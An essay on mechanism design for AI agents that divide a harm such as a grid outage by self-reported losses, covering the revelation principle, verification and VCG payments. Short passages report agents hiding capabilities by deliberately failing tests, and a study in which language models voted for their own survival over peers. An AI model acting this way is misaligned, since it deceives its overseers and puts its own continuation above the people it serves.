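# Truthful reporting when AI agents divide harm by each other's claims

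## Dividing a harm by what each agent reports

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for groups whose members hold private information and use it to their own advantage. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Much of the field deals with things people want, such as goods at auction or a new bridge. The same tools apply when a group must decide which member bears a cost or a risk.

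A group of agents runs into trouble when it divides a harm by what its members say about themselves. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* gives pollution as an example. If a company can win relief by claiming that cleaner production would be expensive, every company has a reason to claim the same. In *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026) describe how the nonprofit GetUsPPE received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic and had to rely on what healthcare facilities said they needed. In the same period, the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states may have asked for more supplies than they needed.

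AI systems already manage inboxes and place trades for their owners, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris note in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026). Such agents may have to settle who bears a harm when each alone knows how badly its own side would suffer.

### Three sites and one hour without power

A grid operator is short of power and must disconnect one of three sites for an hour. This would cost site A 10, site B 20 and site C 40 (in thousands of dollars, say). Each site is represented by an AI agent that knows only its own site's figure. The operator wants to do as little damage as possible, so it announces that each agent must state its site's loss on a scale from 0 to 100 and that it will disconnect the site with the smallest stated loss, breaking ties at random.

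If all three agents report honestly, A goes dark and the damage is 10. But A's agent can shift the outage to B by reporting 21. B's agent can answer with 22 and A's with 23, and once both reports exceed 40, the outage falls on C, whose agent then starts raising its report too. The agents can skip these rounds, because a report of 100 never raises a site's chance of going dark, whatever the other agents report, and often lowers it. Each agent therefore reports 100 from the start. Once all three have done so, none gains by changing its report, since even a report of 99 would guarantee that its site goes dark.

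The operator learns nothing from three identical reports and so decides by random draw. The expected loss is (10 + 20 + 40) / 3, or about 23.3.

| Site | True loss | Loss if all report honestly | Expected loss if all report 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 6.7 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 13.3 |
| All three | | 10 | 23.3 |

A is 6.7 better off, while B and C together are 20 worse off. B and C can't fix this by reporting honestly. If only C's agent goes back to its true figure of 40, C is certain to go dark and the damage is 40, the worst possible result.

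Real grid operators mostly avoid the problem of false reports by not asking customers what an outage would cost them. According to *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), US operators that have to cut customers off follow fixed rules that don't use private valuations, although an interruption costs some sites much more than others. Britain's published rota, set out in the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), splits each distribution network into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and disconnects them in three-hour turns. In the version for short shortages, a new emergency starts with the block after the last one disconnected in the previous emergency.

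A rota over A, B and C causes an average loss of 23.3 per outage, the same as the lottery, so the operator gained nothing by collecting reports under the naive rule. But ignoring the losses can also increase the total harm. In a case study in *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), a round-robin of outages caused losses of 465,640 units, 29% more than the 360,210 under a schedule that took the losses into account. That schedule was built from known loss figures, which an operator who must get them from interested parties doesn't have at the start.

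### Terms

An agent's *type* is the private information that the operator would like to use, which here is 10, 20 or 40. The *mechanism* is the rule that turns the agents' messages into a choice of site and, in some versions, into payments. The operator's rule is a *direct* mechanism because each agent reports its type. In an indirect mechanism, the agents might bid or haggle. An *equilibrium* is a set of reports in which no agent would gain by changing only its own report. Under the naive rule, the only equilibrium is for all three agents to report 100.

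A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful*, or strategy-proof, if honest reporting is at least as good for an agent as any lie, whatever the others report. The naive rule fails this test because A's agent does better by reporting 21 instead of 10. A rota passes, but only because the reports have no effect, so truthfulness is worth little unless the rule also uses the reports.

*Bayesian truthful* is a weaker property. Honest reporting has to be best only on average, given what the agent believes about the others and assuming they are honest. For example, suppose the operator looks only at whether A and B report above or below 30. If both reports fall on the same side, A goes dark; otherwise, B does. If A's agent thinks B is equally likely to be above or below, it expects an even chance of A going dark whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. The same holds for B's agent if it thinks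 likewise about A. But if A's agent learns that B has reported 20, it will report 40 to keep A from going dark. The rule is therefore Bayesian truthful under those beliefs but not dominant-strategy truthful. Designers find the weaker property easier to achieve, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, because the incentive has to hold only in expectation. However, they then have to rely on the agents' beliefs.

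Both properties concern honesty about what the agent believes, which may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a referee whose honest best guess is sometimes incorrect because they don't always see enough of what happened. If A's agent has no sensor on a failing freezer, it can report 10 in good faith when the true harm from the hour would be 30.

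An outcome is *efficient* if the total harm across all agents is as small as possible. Here that means A loses power, and A would lose it again in every later shortage with the same losses, since efficiency doesn't depend on whose turn it is. *Budget balance* means that payments among the agents sum to zero. The budget balances if B and C each pay A 5 for taking the outage, but not if the operator has to add another 10 from its own funds.

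The *default* determines who bears the harm if the agents reach no agreement, and *voluntary participation* means that no agent expects to do worse under the mechanism than under the default. If the default is a lottery, A expects to lose 3.3. A would lose 10 under a mechanism that always picks A to bear the harm and pays it nothing, so A's agent would refuse to take part.

### What the reports are about

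The example gives each site a single number, but such a number can represent several kinds of fact, some of which are much easier to check against evidence than others.

Invoices and meter readings narrow the range of a private cost, such as a spoiled batch or a late order, but they rarely establish the exact figure, because a loss depends on what would have happened without the harm. *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (2022) describes this difficulty for sites that agree to use less electricity when the grid is tight, because the operator can observe what a site consumed but not what it would have consumed otherwise.

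By contrast, the number of people in a building can be checked, at a cost, with an entry log or an inspection. The British code relies on criteria that seem similarly checkable. A site can qualify for protection from the rota if, for instance, an outage would threaten lives within a short time and nobody can reasonably mitigate the risk, or if repair or replacement would cost 10% or more of the value of the site's fixed tangible assets. National Grid tells its customers that organisations have to apply for this protection. Even the 10% test can be only partly checked against records, because the asset value is in the accounts but the repair cost is a forecast by an organisation that wants to stay connected.

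A third kind of report concerns capability, such as whether a site could run for an hour on its own generator. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (2026) notes that the utility Dominion requires data centre applicants to disclose whether their backup generators or batteries can help manage demand. Bergemann, Koh and Morris build their theory on the fact that an agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose but can't fake one it lacks. They treat a passed test as a form of *hard evidence*, meaning proof that an agent can withhold but can't forge.

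When agents divide a harm, this asymmetry puts the operator at a disadvantage. It makes sense to disconnect the site with a generator, so its agent gains by hiding the generator, and a failed test proves little. An inspector may still find a generator, but the ability to move an hour's computing work to another city is harder to spot.

Harm can also include what people feel. If C is a care home, part of its 40 may be the fear of residents who sit in the dark for an hour. A nurse can note who called out and a monitor can record a pulse, but neither measures the fear, and no later inspection can measure it either.

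Real questionnaires mix facts that can be checked with facts that can't. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes how communities across North America rank households for scarce homelessness services, in part through short self-reported forms about housing history, health and social support. A former landlord could confirm some of the housing history and a clinic some of the health information, but for much of the social support there is only the applicant's word. The designer's problem with checkable facts is mainly the resources needed to check them, but for the rest, the rule itself has to give the agent a reason to be honest.

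### How a harm differs from a good

Some auction theory carries over to dividing a harm if we treat the harm as a good with negative value, but several things change.

First, somebody must take the harm. A seller who distrusts the bids can keep the painting, but the operator in a shortage still has to impose the outage on someone. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) defines bads as items that cause disutility and that nobody can throw away, such as teaching loads and noxious facilities that cities must share. In *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements* (2024), every chore also has to go to someone, but the agents may have unequal responsibilities that add up to one. Under that approach, a site whose own demand caused the shortage might be responsible for half of the outages.

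Dividing a harm also removes one reason not to exaggerate. In the model of Salamat and colleagues, a facility that overstates its need may receive more supplies than it can use, and the excess leaves it worse off. An agent trying to avoid an outage faces no similar risk, because a site can't be spared too much. The three agents stopped at 100 only because that was the top of the operator's scale.

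An agent may also have no right to refuse. *Fair imposition* (Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a centre that must assign a task to one of several agents, where each agent's cost is known only to that agent. In one example, a company has to cancel the upgrade of one of its three factories, and only the local managers know how much each upgrade would add to output. Since the centre can impose both the task and any payments, Porter and his co-authors drop the requirement of voluntary participation and instead limit how much any one agent may lose. Participation is often compulsory in grid emergencies too. The Long Island Power Authority, for example, requires the operator of a large facility to reduce its load in an emergency as the system operator directs.

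Where agents can refuse, the default determines whose consent the group needs. Suppose C goes dark unless the three agree otherwise. Moving the outage to A would reduce the total loss by 30, and C's agent would accept, but A's agent has no reason to agree without compensation. If A goes dark by default, with the same losses at each site, the efficient outcome is already in place and nobody has to consent. In the task-assignment model of *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (2026), each agent may insist on the share of tasks it would have had under the status quo. Bogomolnaia and colleagues use equal division as the default, so that no agent bears more than 1/n of the loss it would suffer from the whole burden. With three sites, the limits are 3.3 for A, 6.7 for B and 13.3 for C, the same as the expected losses in the lottery.

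Dividing bads also differs mathematically from dividing goods. The competitive rule, a well-known way to divide several items, gives everyone an equal budget in an artificial currency and sets prices at which every item is taken. With goods, each person buys the best bundle the budget allows, and the rule produces a single result in terms of welfare, which changes smoothly as stated preferences change. With bads, each person must take on a full budget's worth of burden and picks the least unpleasant bundle. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that there can then be a great many results, and that every method of selecting one jumps at some point. Near such a jump, a very small change in one agent's report can shift a large part of the burden, which is awkward for a rule that relies on self-reports.

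### The agent and its principal

The owner of site A bears the outage and an AI agent sends the report, so they are separate parties, though they have counted as one so far. Economists call the owner the *principal*. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that systems built from language models fit the principal-agent framework, because an agent holds information that its principal can't see, such as the contents of its context window, and may pursue goals of its own. The gap between what the principal intended and what happens is called the agency loss. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, includes the agent's objective in its private type, along with its abilities, beliefs and access to information, so the designer may not even know what the agent is trying to achieve.

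If the agent only serves its owner, the analysis above stands, and A's agent reports 100 because A gains by it. The figures change if the agent has a stake of its own, for instance if the outage would also shut down the server it runs on. There is some evidence that such a stake can affect behaviour. In the simulated fishing community of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), seven of eight language models favoured their own survival over a peer's when voting on removing a member. Without further guidance, the agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when scarcity was fatal. Adding an instruction to act in their own interest lowered the second figure to 2.5%. The agents were voting rather than reporting losses, so these results don't show that the models would misreport. They do suggest that an agent's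 stake depends heavily on a line of instruction, which its owner may well write.

The distinction between an agent and its owner determines whom the designer's incentives must influence. A fine for a false report is charged to the owner, so it won't deter an agent that is indifferent to the owner's bills. Training the agent to be scrupulously honest doesn't solve the problem either, because an owner who gains from a high figure can give the agent inflated accounts, and the agent will then report the false figure in good faith.

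## The revelation principle and its limits

The naive rule failed, but the operator choosing among three sites can try many others. It could hold an auction, let the agents haggle, or send out a questionnaire and weigh the answers by some formula. It can't work out the equilibria of every such scheme, and the *revelation principle* means it doesn't have to. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which every agent reports its type honestly and the outcomes are the same. The operator can therefore limit its search to direct mechanisms in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

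### Statement and proof

The principle has a version for each kind of truthfulness. For the dominant-strategy version, suppose every agent in a mechanism always has a message that is at least as good for it as any other, whatever the other agents send. Then some dominant-strategy truthful direct mechanism gives the same outcome for every combination of types. For the Bayesian version, suppose only that each agent's message is best on average, given its beliefs about the others' types and assuming they follow their equilibrium strategies. Then some Bayesian truthful direct mechanism gives the same outcomes.

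Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Several economists then independently extended it to the Bayesian case, including Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin in a joint 1979 paper and Roger Myerson in the same year. In 1982 and 1986, Myerson extended it further to agents who also take unobserved actions and to mechanisms with several stages.

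The proof is short. Write s(t) for the message that an agent of type t sends in equilibrium.

1. Take any mechanism and one of its equilibria.
2. Build a direct mechanism from it. Each agent reports a type, and the operator looks up the message s(t) that an agent of that type would have sent. The operator enters these messages into the original rule and carries out the result.
3. If every agent reports honestly, the operator enters exactly the messages that the agents would have sent themselves, so the outcome is the same as before.
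4. Now suppose that an agent of type t could gain by reporting some other type t′. The operator would then enter s(t′) for it. But the agent could have sent s(t′) in the original mechanism too, and it would have gained there by the same amount. That contradicts step 1, because nobody can gain by changing only its own message in an equilibrium.

The same steps work for both versions. If an agent's message is best whatever the others send, it is also best against the messages the operator enters for them, even if they misreport. If the message is best only on average against the others' equilibrium messages, honesty is best only on average and only while the others are honest. In both cases, the operator already exaggerates on each agent's behalf, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate in its report.

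### Two sites and an outside fund

Suppose an operator must choose which of two sites will take an outage, which would cost each site between 0 and 1. Each site's agent knows its own site's cost, c, and considers every value in that range equally likely for the other. The operator asks both agents to name a price. The site with the lower price takes the outage and is paid that price from an outside fund, while the other site stays on and receives nothing.

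An agent gains nothing by asking for exactly its cost, c, so it asks for more. In equilibrium it asks for (1 + c)/2, halfway between its cost and 1. Suppose the other agent follows this formula. An ask of b, between 1/2 and 1, is then the lower one with probability 2(1 − b), and it brings in b − c when it is. The expected gain is 2(1 − b)(b − c), a parabola that is zero at b = c and b = 1, so it peaks at the midpoint, (1 + c)/2. An ask below 1/2 is certain to be the lower one, but so is an ask of 1/2, which brings in more.

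To build the equivalent direct mechanism, the operator asks for costs instead of prices and applies the formula itself. The site with the lower report, r, goes dark and receives (1 + r)/2. If the other agent is honest, a report of r is the lower one with probability 1 − r, so the expected gain is (1 − r)((1 + r)/2 − c). This parabola is zero at r = 1 and r = 2c − 1, and the midpoint is now c itself. A site with a cost of 0.4 would face these choices:

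| Report | Payment if it goes dark | Chance of going dark | Gain if it goes dark | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 (honest) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Truthful reporting doesn't save the fund any money, because the operator's formula now includes the markup that the agents used to add to their asks. Under both rules, the site with the lower cost shuts down, at an average cost of 1/3, and the fund pays 2/3 on average.

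The new rule is Bayesian truthful but not dominant-strategy truthful, because the original equilibrium also relied on beliefs. If the agent with a cost of 0.4 learned that the other agent had reported 0.9, it would report 0.89 and collect 0.945 instead of 0.7.

### What the principle leaves open

The revelation principle doesn't make an arbitrary rule truthful. If the operator uses the steps above to convert the naive rule for the three sites, the operator enters 100 for each site whatever the agent reports, then draws at random. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, but the result is the same lottery as before.

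The revelation principle is mainly useful for ruling outcomes out. It gives a necessary condition for an outcome to be attainable, but Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often take it for a sufficient one. Suppose the operator wants to disconnect the site with the smallest loss every time and pay nobody. The direct mechanism for this is the naive rule, under which A's agent does better by exaggerating. So no auction, questionnaire or round of haggling can achieve that result in equilibrium without payments either.

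The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. There may be others, and Hammond notes that the honest one isn't always the most plausible. Hammond cites a 1984 result by Joel Demski and David Sappington, in which two agents who know about each other can switch together to a dishonest equilibrium that leaves both better off.

*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a simple example. Two agents each have type 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each reports 0 or 1. Both get 0 if both are honest or both lie, and both get −1 if only one lies, so each wants to do whatever the other does. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to be honest and also for both to lie. The designer does best when both are honest and worse in every other equilibrium.

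Whitmeyer then gives each agent a third message, C. Whatever the other agent does, C gives a higher payoff than a false report. Once false reports are ruled out, an honest report is better than C. No agent sends C in equilibrium, but adding it makes honest reporting the only equilibrium. A direct mechanism can't do this because it has only one message for each type. Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. An operator that worries about the worst equilibrium may do better with a mechanism that isn't direct.

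Payments can solve the problem too, if the agents' types are independent and each agent cares only about its own type. Whitmeyer starts from a direct mechanism in which honesty is strictly best on average and adds side payments that depend on how often each report comes up. If the other agents are honest, these payments average zero for every report an agent might make, so honesty stays an equilibrium. In a dishonest equilibrium, some reports come up more or less often than they would if agents were honest, and the side payments give at least one agent a reason to change its report. Whitmeyer scales these payments up until no dishonest equilibrium survives. An operator would therefore need agents that can pay large sums, and a small site may not be able to.

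Another weakness of the Bayesian version is that the operator has to know what the agents believe. The formula (1 + r)/2 is right only if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose both agents know that costs never exceed 0.5, but the operator doesn't. Under the original rule, where agents name a price, an agent with a cost of 0.4 would lower its price from 0.7 to 0.45, and the site with the lower cost would still go dark. Under the direct version, if the other agent is honest, the same agent expects to gain about 0.12 by reporting 0.15 but only 0.06 by honestly reporting 0.4.

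Whitmeyer shows that this problem is general. When at least two agents have two or more possible types, the revelation principle can fail unless the designer knows the agents' shared beliefs exactly. The designer can solve this by asking the agents to report those beliefs too, though honesty is again only one possible equilibrium. A dominant-strategy truthful mechanism avoids the problem because honesty is best whatever an agent believes.

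### Commitment and free communication

In step 2 of the proof, the operator promises to use each report in a particular way. An agent that truthfully reports a cost of 0.4 has to trust that its site will get 0.7 for the outage, because an operator that could change its mind after seeing the report could offer 0.41 instead. The proof therefore doesn't cover operators that can't commit to such a promise, and a different theory is needed for them.

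The proof also assumes a single operator. If two grid companies run separate schemes, an agent reporting to one has information about the other's scheme, which may affect what it reports. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies competing designers who tell some agents more than others about how their mechanisms work.

The proof also assumes that communication imposes no burden. Suppose an operator asks site A's agent whether the site would go dark for a payment of 15. The agent answers yes or no, and the operator learns only whether A's loss is below 15. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the agent reports the exact loss and the operator works out the answer. The outcome is the same, but A's owner has disclosed its costs to a company it will have to deal with again. The principle doesn't account for the harm this disclosure might do, or for the work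 of calculating an exact loss when a rough estimate would be enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that much of the early work on mechanisms dealt with informational and computational burdens of this kind and mostly left incentives aside.

If communication is free, however, more of it doesn't help. Forges et al. (2024) describe the general version of the principle, which Myerson proved in 1982: no communication process, however complicated, can do better than the best direct mechanism. Lengthy negotiation between the agents and the operator can't achieve anything that a single round of private reports and instructions couldn't.

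### When evidence rules out some lies

Step 4 also requires that an agent of type t could have sent the message s(t′). This is true if messages are only words. It may be false if a claim needs supporting documents, because the agent may not have the documents that type t′ would have used.

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied an agent whose available messages depend on its true type. They found the exact condition under which the revelation principle still holds, called the *nested range condition*. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can pass for the third. Formally, let C(t) be the set of types that an agent of type t can claim to be, including t itself. Whenever t′ is in C(t), C(t′) must be a subset of C(t).

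The condition fails in the following example. A site's loss from an outage is low, medium or high, and its agent must back its report with records. By choosing which invoices to show, the agent can overstate the loss by one level but not two, and it can always understate the loss. The operator wants to switch off a site with a low loss and keep sites with medium or high losses on. Every agent wants its site to stay on.

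| True loss | Grades the agent can document | Outcome the operator wants | Report if only "high" keeps the power on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low, medium | goes dark | low or medium |
| Medium | low, medium, high | stays on | high |
| High | low, medium, high | stays on | high |

No truthful direct mechanism can keep medium-loss sites on while cutting power to low-loss sites. If the operator spares sites that report "medium", low-loss sites will report "medium" too. The operator can separate the two by sparing only sites that report "high", a grade low-loss sites can't document, and relying on medium-loss sites to exaggerate their losses.

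The proof fails at step 4. In the original mechanism, a low-loss site couldn't copy a medium-loss site, because that would have required documenting a high loss. In the direct version it only has to report "medium", and the operator then enters "high" for it, a message the site could never have sent itself. If the nested range condition held, a low-loss site that could pass for medium could also pass for high, and the proof would work.

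Under the rule in the table, an AI agent whose developers trained it never to exaggerate reports "medium" for a medium-loss site, and the site loses power even though the operator meant to spare it. Sites whose agents exaggerate are treated as the operator intended. An operator that expects both kinds of agent can't tell whether a report of "medium" comes from an honest agent for a medium-loss site or an exaggerating agent for a low-loss one.

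When the revelation principle fails, the operator's search also becomes harder. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the number of types grows. This holds even when there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences, as in the example above.

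The failure depends partly on what counts as a direct mechanism. Myerson's 1982 framework already covers agents who act as well as report, and submitting a document is a kind of action. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show that Myerson's general principle applies directly once evidence is included in this way. In the example, the agent would first tell the operator its type without proof, and the operator would then tell it which grade to document. An agent that says "medium" has to produce the file for "high". A low-loss site can't produce that file, so it gains nothing by saying "medium". Every agent can now be honest in its first message, although the medium-loss site still submits an inflated file at the operator's request.

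The operator may also do better if the agent doesn't know in advance which document it will have to show. The survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) gives an example with three types of agent. One has only document 1, another has only document 2, and the third has both, but an agent can show only one document. The designer wants to give $1 to the type with both. It asks any agent that claims to have both for one of the two, chosen at random, and fines the agent $10 if it can't comply. An agent with one document that claimed to have both would get the dollar half the time and pay the fine the other half, losing $4.50 on average, so it doesn't make the claim. Ben-Porath and his co-authors concede that such large fines are unnatural in many settings.

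The random request becomes unnecessary if each agent can present at once everything it could ever prove, a condition known as *normality*. Agents then only need to report their type and submit all their evidence. If the designer penalizes any agent that leaves out evidence its report implies it has, the only lies left to deter are those in which an agent poses as another type and holds the strongest evidence that type could offer. Similar versions of the principle hold when the operator can pay to check a claim, as *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) shows for one such setting.

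### Agents that can hide a capability but not fake one

*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) finds that hard evidence, which an agent can withhold but not forge, meets the nested range condition in one setting. Bergemann and colleagues use the same asymmetry to prove a revelation principle for AI agents, whose types include their aims and abilities, as in Tian's model. They define a *verification order*, in which one type ranks at least as high as another if it can pass every test the other can pass. Every type can pass its own tests. The order is also transitive, which is the nested range condition again. If a first type can pass the tests of a second, and the second can pass those of a third, then the first can pass those of the third.

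Backup power has this property. Suppose a site has no generator, fuel for one hour, or fuel for two. A site with two hours of fuel can pass for one with an hour's worth, and either can pass for a site with no generator, but no site can pass a test that needs more fuel than it has. So of the six conceivable lies, only the three understatements are feasible. The documented losses in the earlier example lack this property, because a site could exaggerate its claim by one step but not by two.

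In this model the agent also acts after it reports. The operator replies with a recommended plan, the agent receives some private information, and it then chooses an action from those it is able to take. A direct mechanism therefore has to make it worthwhile for the agent both to report its type honestly and to follow the recommendation. It also has to recommend only actions that an agent of the reported type could take. Bergemann and his co-authors prove that such direct mechanisms can achieve exactly the same outcomes as all the indirect mechanisms in their model, which allow one round of communication before the agent acts.

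Their proof follows the original except at step 4, which they repair by assuming that whenever one type can pass for another, it can also send every message the other could send. A site with two hours of fuel that poses as a site with none can therefore send whatever message a site with none would have sent. Any lie that is possible in the direct mechanism was thus already possible in the indirect one, where it was unprofitable in equilibrium. The assumption also means that the operator can't send a message for an agent that the agent couldn't have sent itself. The converse uses transitivity, which ensures that every direct mechanism also counts as one of the indirect mechanisms in the model.

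Honesty and obedience can't be checked separately, because an agent may lie and then disobey. For example, a site with a hidden generator could report that it has none. The operator tells it to halt production for an hour and offers compensation for the lost output. The site then starts its generator, loses no output and keeps the compensation. An operator that considered only lies followed by obedience would miss this plan, because a site that really halted production might gain nothing from lying. The incentive condition in the theorem covers every combination of lying and disobeying.

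The theorem covers a single agent, and it has the same gap that Whitmeyer examines, which is that honesty and obedience form one equilibrium but there may be others. Bergemann and his co-authors leave the design of mechanisms in which every equilibrium is acceptable to future work, which they say could help to deter collusion. With several agents, they expand each agent's type to include its beliefs about the others' types, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. In practice, an operator that wanted a full report would have to ask each agent for all of these beliefs as well as a loss figure.

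Tian extends the result to relationships that last for many periods, in which an agent's type can change and its report today may affect how the operator treats it later. A direct mechanism can still replace an indirect one, but honesty and obedience have to be in the agent's interest in every period, counting the later consequences. A site that admits to having a generator may become the first one the operator cuts off in every future shortage. To get an honest answer today, the operator has to compensate the site for those later outages too, and the site has to believe that it will.

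## Payments that make honest reports the best choice

The naive rule fails because site A's agent can push the outage onto site B without paying. If A's owner had to pay for the 20 of damage this does to B, its agent would rather accept the outage and lose 10. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule generalizes this idea. It makes honest reporting each agent's best choice, whatever the others report, and always picks the outcome with the smallest total harm. Its weakness is that the payments rarely sum to zero.

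### Paying for the harm shifted onto others

The operator collects the reports and chooses the outcome with the smallest total reported loss. Each agent then pays the difference between what the others lose under this outcome and what they would have lost if the operator had ignored that agent's report.

When A, B and C honestly report harms of 10, 20 and 40, the operator disconnects A. If the operator had ignored B's report, it would have disconnected B, and A and C would have lost nothing. Because of B's report, A loses 10, so B pays 10. C pays 10 for the same reason. A's report causes the others no loss, so A pays nothing. Each site ends up 10 worse off, A from the outage and B and C from their payments, which take a total of 20 out of the group.

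Suppose A's agent reports 21 to shift the outage to B. B then loses 20, so A pays 20 instead of losing 10 from the outage. A report of 15 changes nothing, because A still has the outage and pays nothing. B's agent might report 5 to avoid its payment, but then B has the outage and loses 20 instead of paying 10. Reporting 100 doesn't help B either, because A's report sets B's payment. Each site's price for staying on is the lowest report among the others, which its own report can't change. That price is 20 for A and 10 for B and C. With an honest report, a site pays only when staying on is worth the price.

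The same argument works for any number of agents and outcomes. Suppose outcome k causes agent i a true loss of Lᵢ(k), and the other agents report a combined loss of R₋ᵢ(k). After its payment, agent i has lost

Lᵢ(k) + R₋ᵢ(k) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ is what the others would have lost if the operator had ignored i. The agent can't influence hᵢ, so it wants the first two terms to be as small as possible. The operator picks the outcome that minimises i's reported loss plus R₋ᵢ(k). If i reports honestly, these are the same sum, so a lie can only make the operator minimise the wrong thing. The proof covers lies by one agent at a time and doesn't rule out collusion.

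The operator can't just hand the 20 back. If it split the money equally, each site would get 6.7, but A's agent could then raise A's refund to 12.7 by reporting 19, because B and C would pay 19 each. Minehart and Neeman (2002), in *Effective Siting of Waste Treatment Facilities*, note that VCG payments almost always leave either a surplus or a deficit. Because the operator keeps the 20, the sites together lose 30 under this rule, compared with an expected 23.3 under the lottery that results when everyone lies. Only C is better off than in the lottery.

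### Paying the site that goes dark

In the calculation above, the operator ignored A's report, but site A could still go dark. The operator could instead calculate what would happen if A weren't there at all. B would then go dark and lose 20, so A's presence saves the others 20, and A receives 20. If B or C were absent instead, the outage would still fall on A, so B and C pay nothing. A ends up 10 better off, B and C lose nothing, and the operator has to find 20 from outside the group to deal with an outage that does 10 of damage.

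A and B still gain nothing if their agents lie. If A's agent reports 21, A gives up a payment of 20 to avoid a loss of 10. If B's agent reports 5, B receives 10 for an outage that causes it a loss of 20. This version is a second-price auction in reverse. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed setting the price at the second-highest bid in a sale or the second-lowest in a purchase.

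The two versions differ only in hᵢ. Honesty remains an agent's best choice when the operator raises or lowers its payment by any amount that depends only on the others' reports. Here, the change gives each site the lowest report among the other two, which is 20 for A and 10 each for B and C. These amounts total 40, turning a surplus of 20 into a deficit of 20. A designer can look for a better adjustment between the two versions.

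### Imposing a task fairly

Porter and colleagues looked for such an adjustment for a centre that can impose both the task and the payments. They call a rule *k-fair* if no agent ever loses more than the kth-lowest cost divided by the number of agents. For the three sites, the limit is 3.3 under 1-fairness, 6.7 under 2-fairness and 13.3 under 3-fairness. VCG with charges isn't even 3-fair. If each site stood to lose 10, the limit would be 3.3, but one site would go dark and the others would pay 10 each.

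They prove that no dominant-strategy truthful rule can be 2-fair without sometimes running a deficit. The three sites show why. As long as A goes dark, the amount it receives can't depend on its own report, or its agent would report whatever figure paid best. The amount must therefore be enough even if A's loss were just under 20. Since 2-fairness would then let A lose only 6.7, A must receive at least 13.3. B's charge can't depend on B's report either, so it must be low enough even if B's loss were just above 10, where 2-fairness would limit the charge to 3.3. The same goes for C. The operator therefore collects at most 6.7 but must pay A at least 13.3.

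However, a rule that never runs a deficit can be 3-fair. Porter and his co-authors' *Fair3* pays the site that goes dark the second-lowest report, then charges every site a third (1/n with n agents) of the second-lowest report among the other sites. A receives 20 and pays 13.3, B pays 13.3 and C pays 6.7, so the operator keeps 13.3. B pays twice as much as C, although an outage would hurt it half as much. Porter and his co-authors call this a *competence penalty* and prove that a truthful rule with no deficit can't always avoid it, even if it only has to keep each agent's loss below the highest cost divided by n.

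If the operator can contribute some money, it can do better with *BoundedFair1*, which uses the lowest report among the others instead of the second-lowest. A then receives a net 13.3, B and C pay 3.3 each, and the operator adds 6.7. This rule is 1-fair, has no competence penalty, and never costs the operator more than the gap between the two lowest costs. Porter and his co-authors were thinking of the US military, which relies heavily on civilian aircraft. If the two cheapest airlines could fly a mission for $750,000 and $800,000, the government would contribute at most $50,000.

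### Auctions for unwanted facilities

Waste plants raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a region needs one but no community wants to host it. Minehart and Neeman report that Massachusetts tried to site six hazardous waste facilities between 1981 and 1990 under laws that relied on incentives, and all six attempts failed.

Kunreuther, Kleindorfer and Yaksick (1985), in *The Role of Compensation for Siting Noxious Facilities*, argue that VCG with charges is unsuitable for siting such facilities. In their example, three communities would lose $8, $5 and $8 by hosting a facility and would gain $4, $4 and $7 if it went elsewhere. The second is the best host, with a net benefit to the region of $6. But the rule gives the host nothing and charges each of the other two $9. The communities end up $5, $5 and $2 worse off than with no facility, so none would agree to the procedure.

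They propose a low-bid auction instead. Each community bids the compensation it would need, and the lowest bidder hosts the facility and receives its bid. With n communities, every other community pays its own bid divided by n − 1, so a community that bids higher pays more if it doesn't become the host. Kunreuther and Kleindorfer developed the idea further in a 1986 article.

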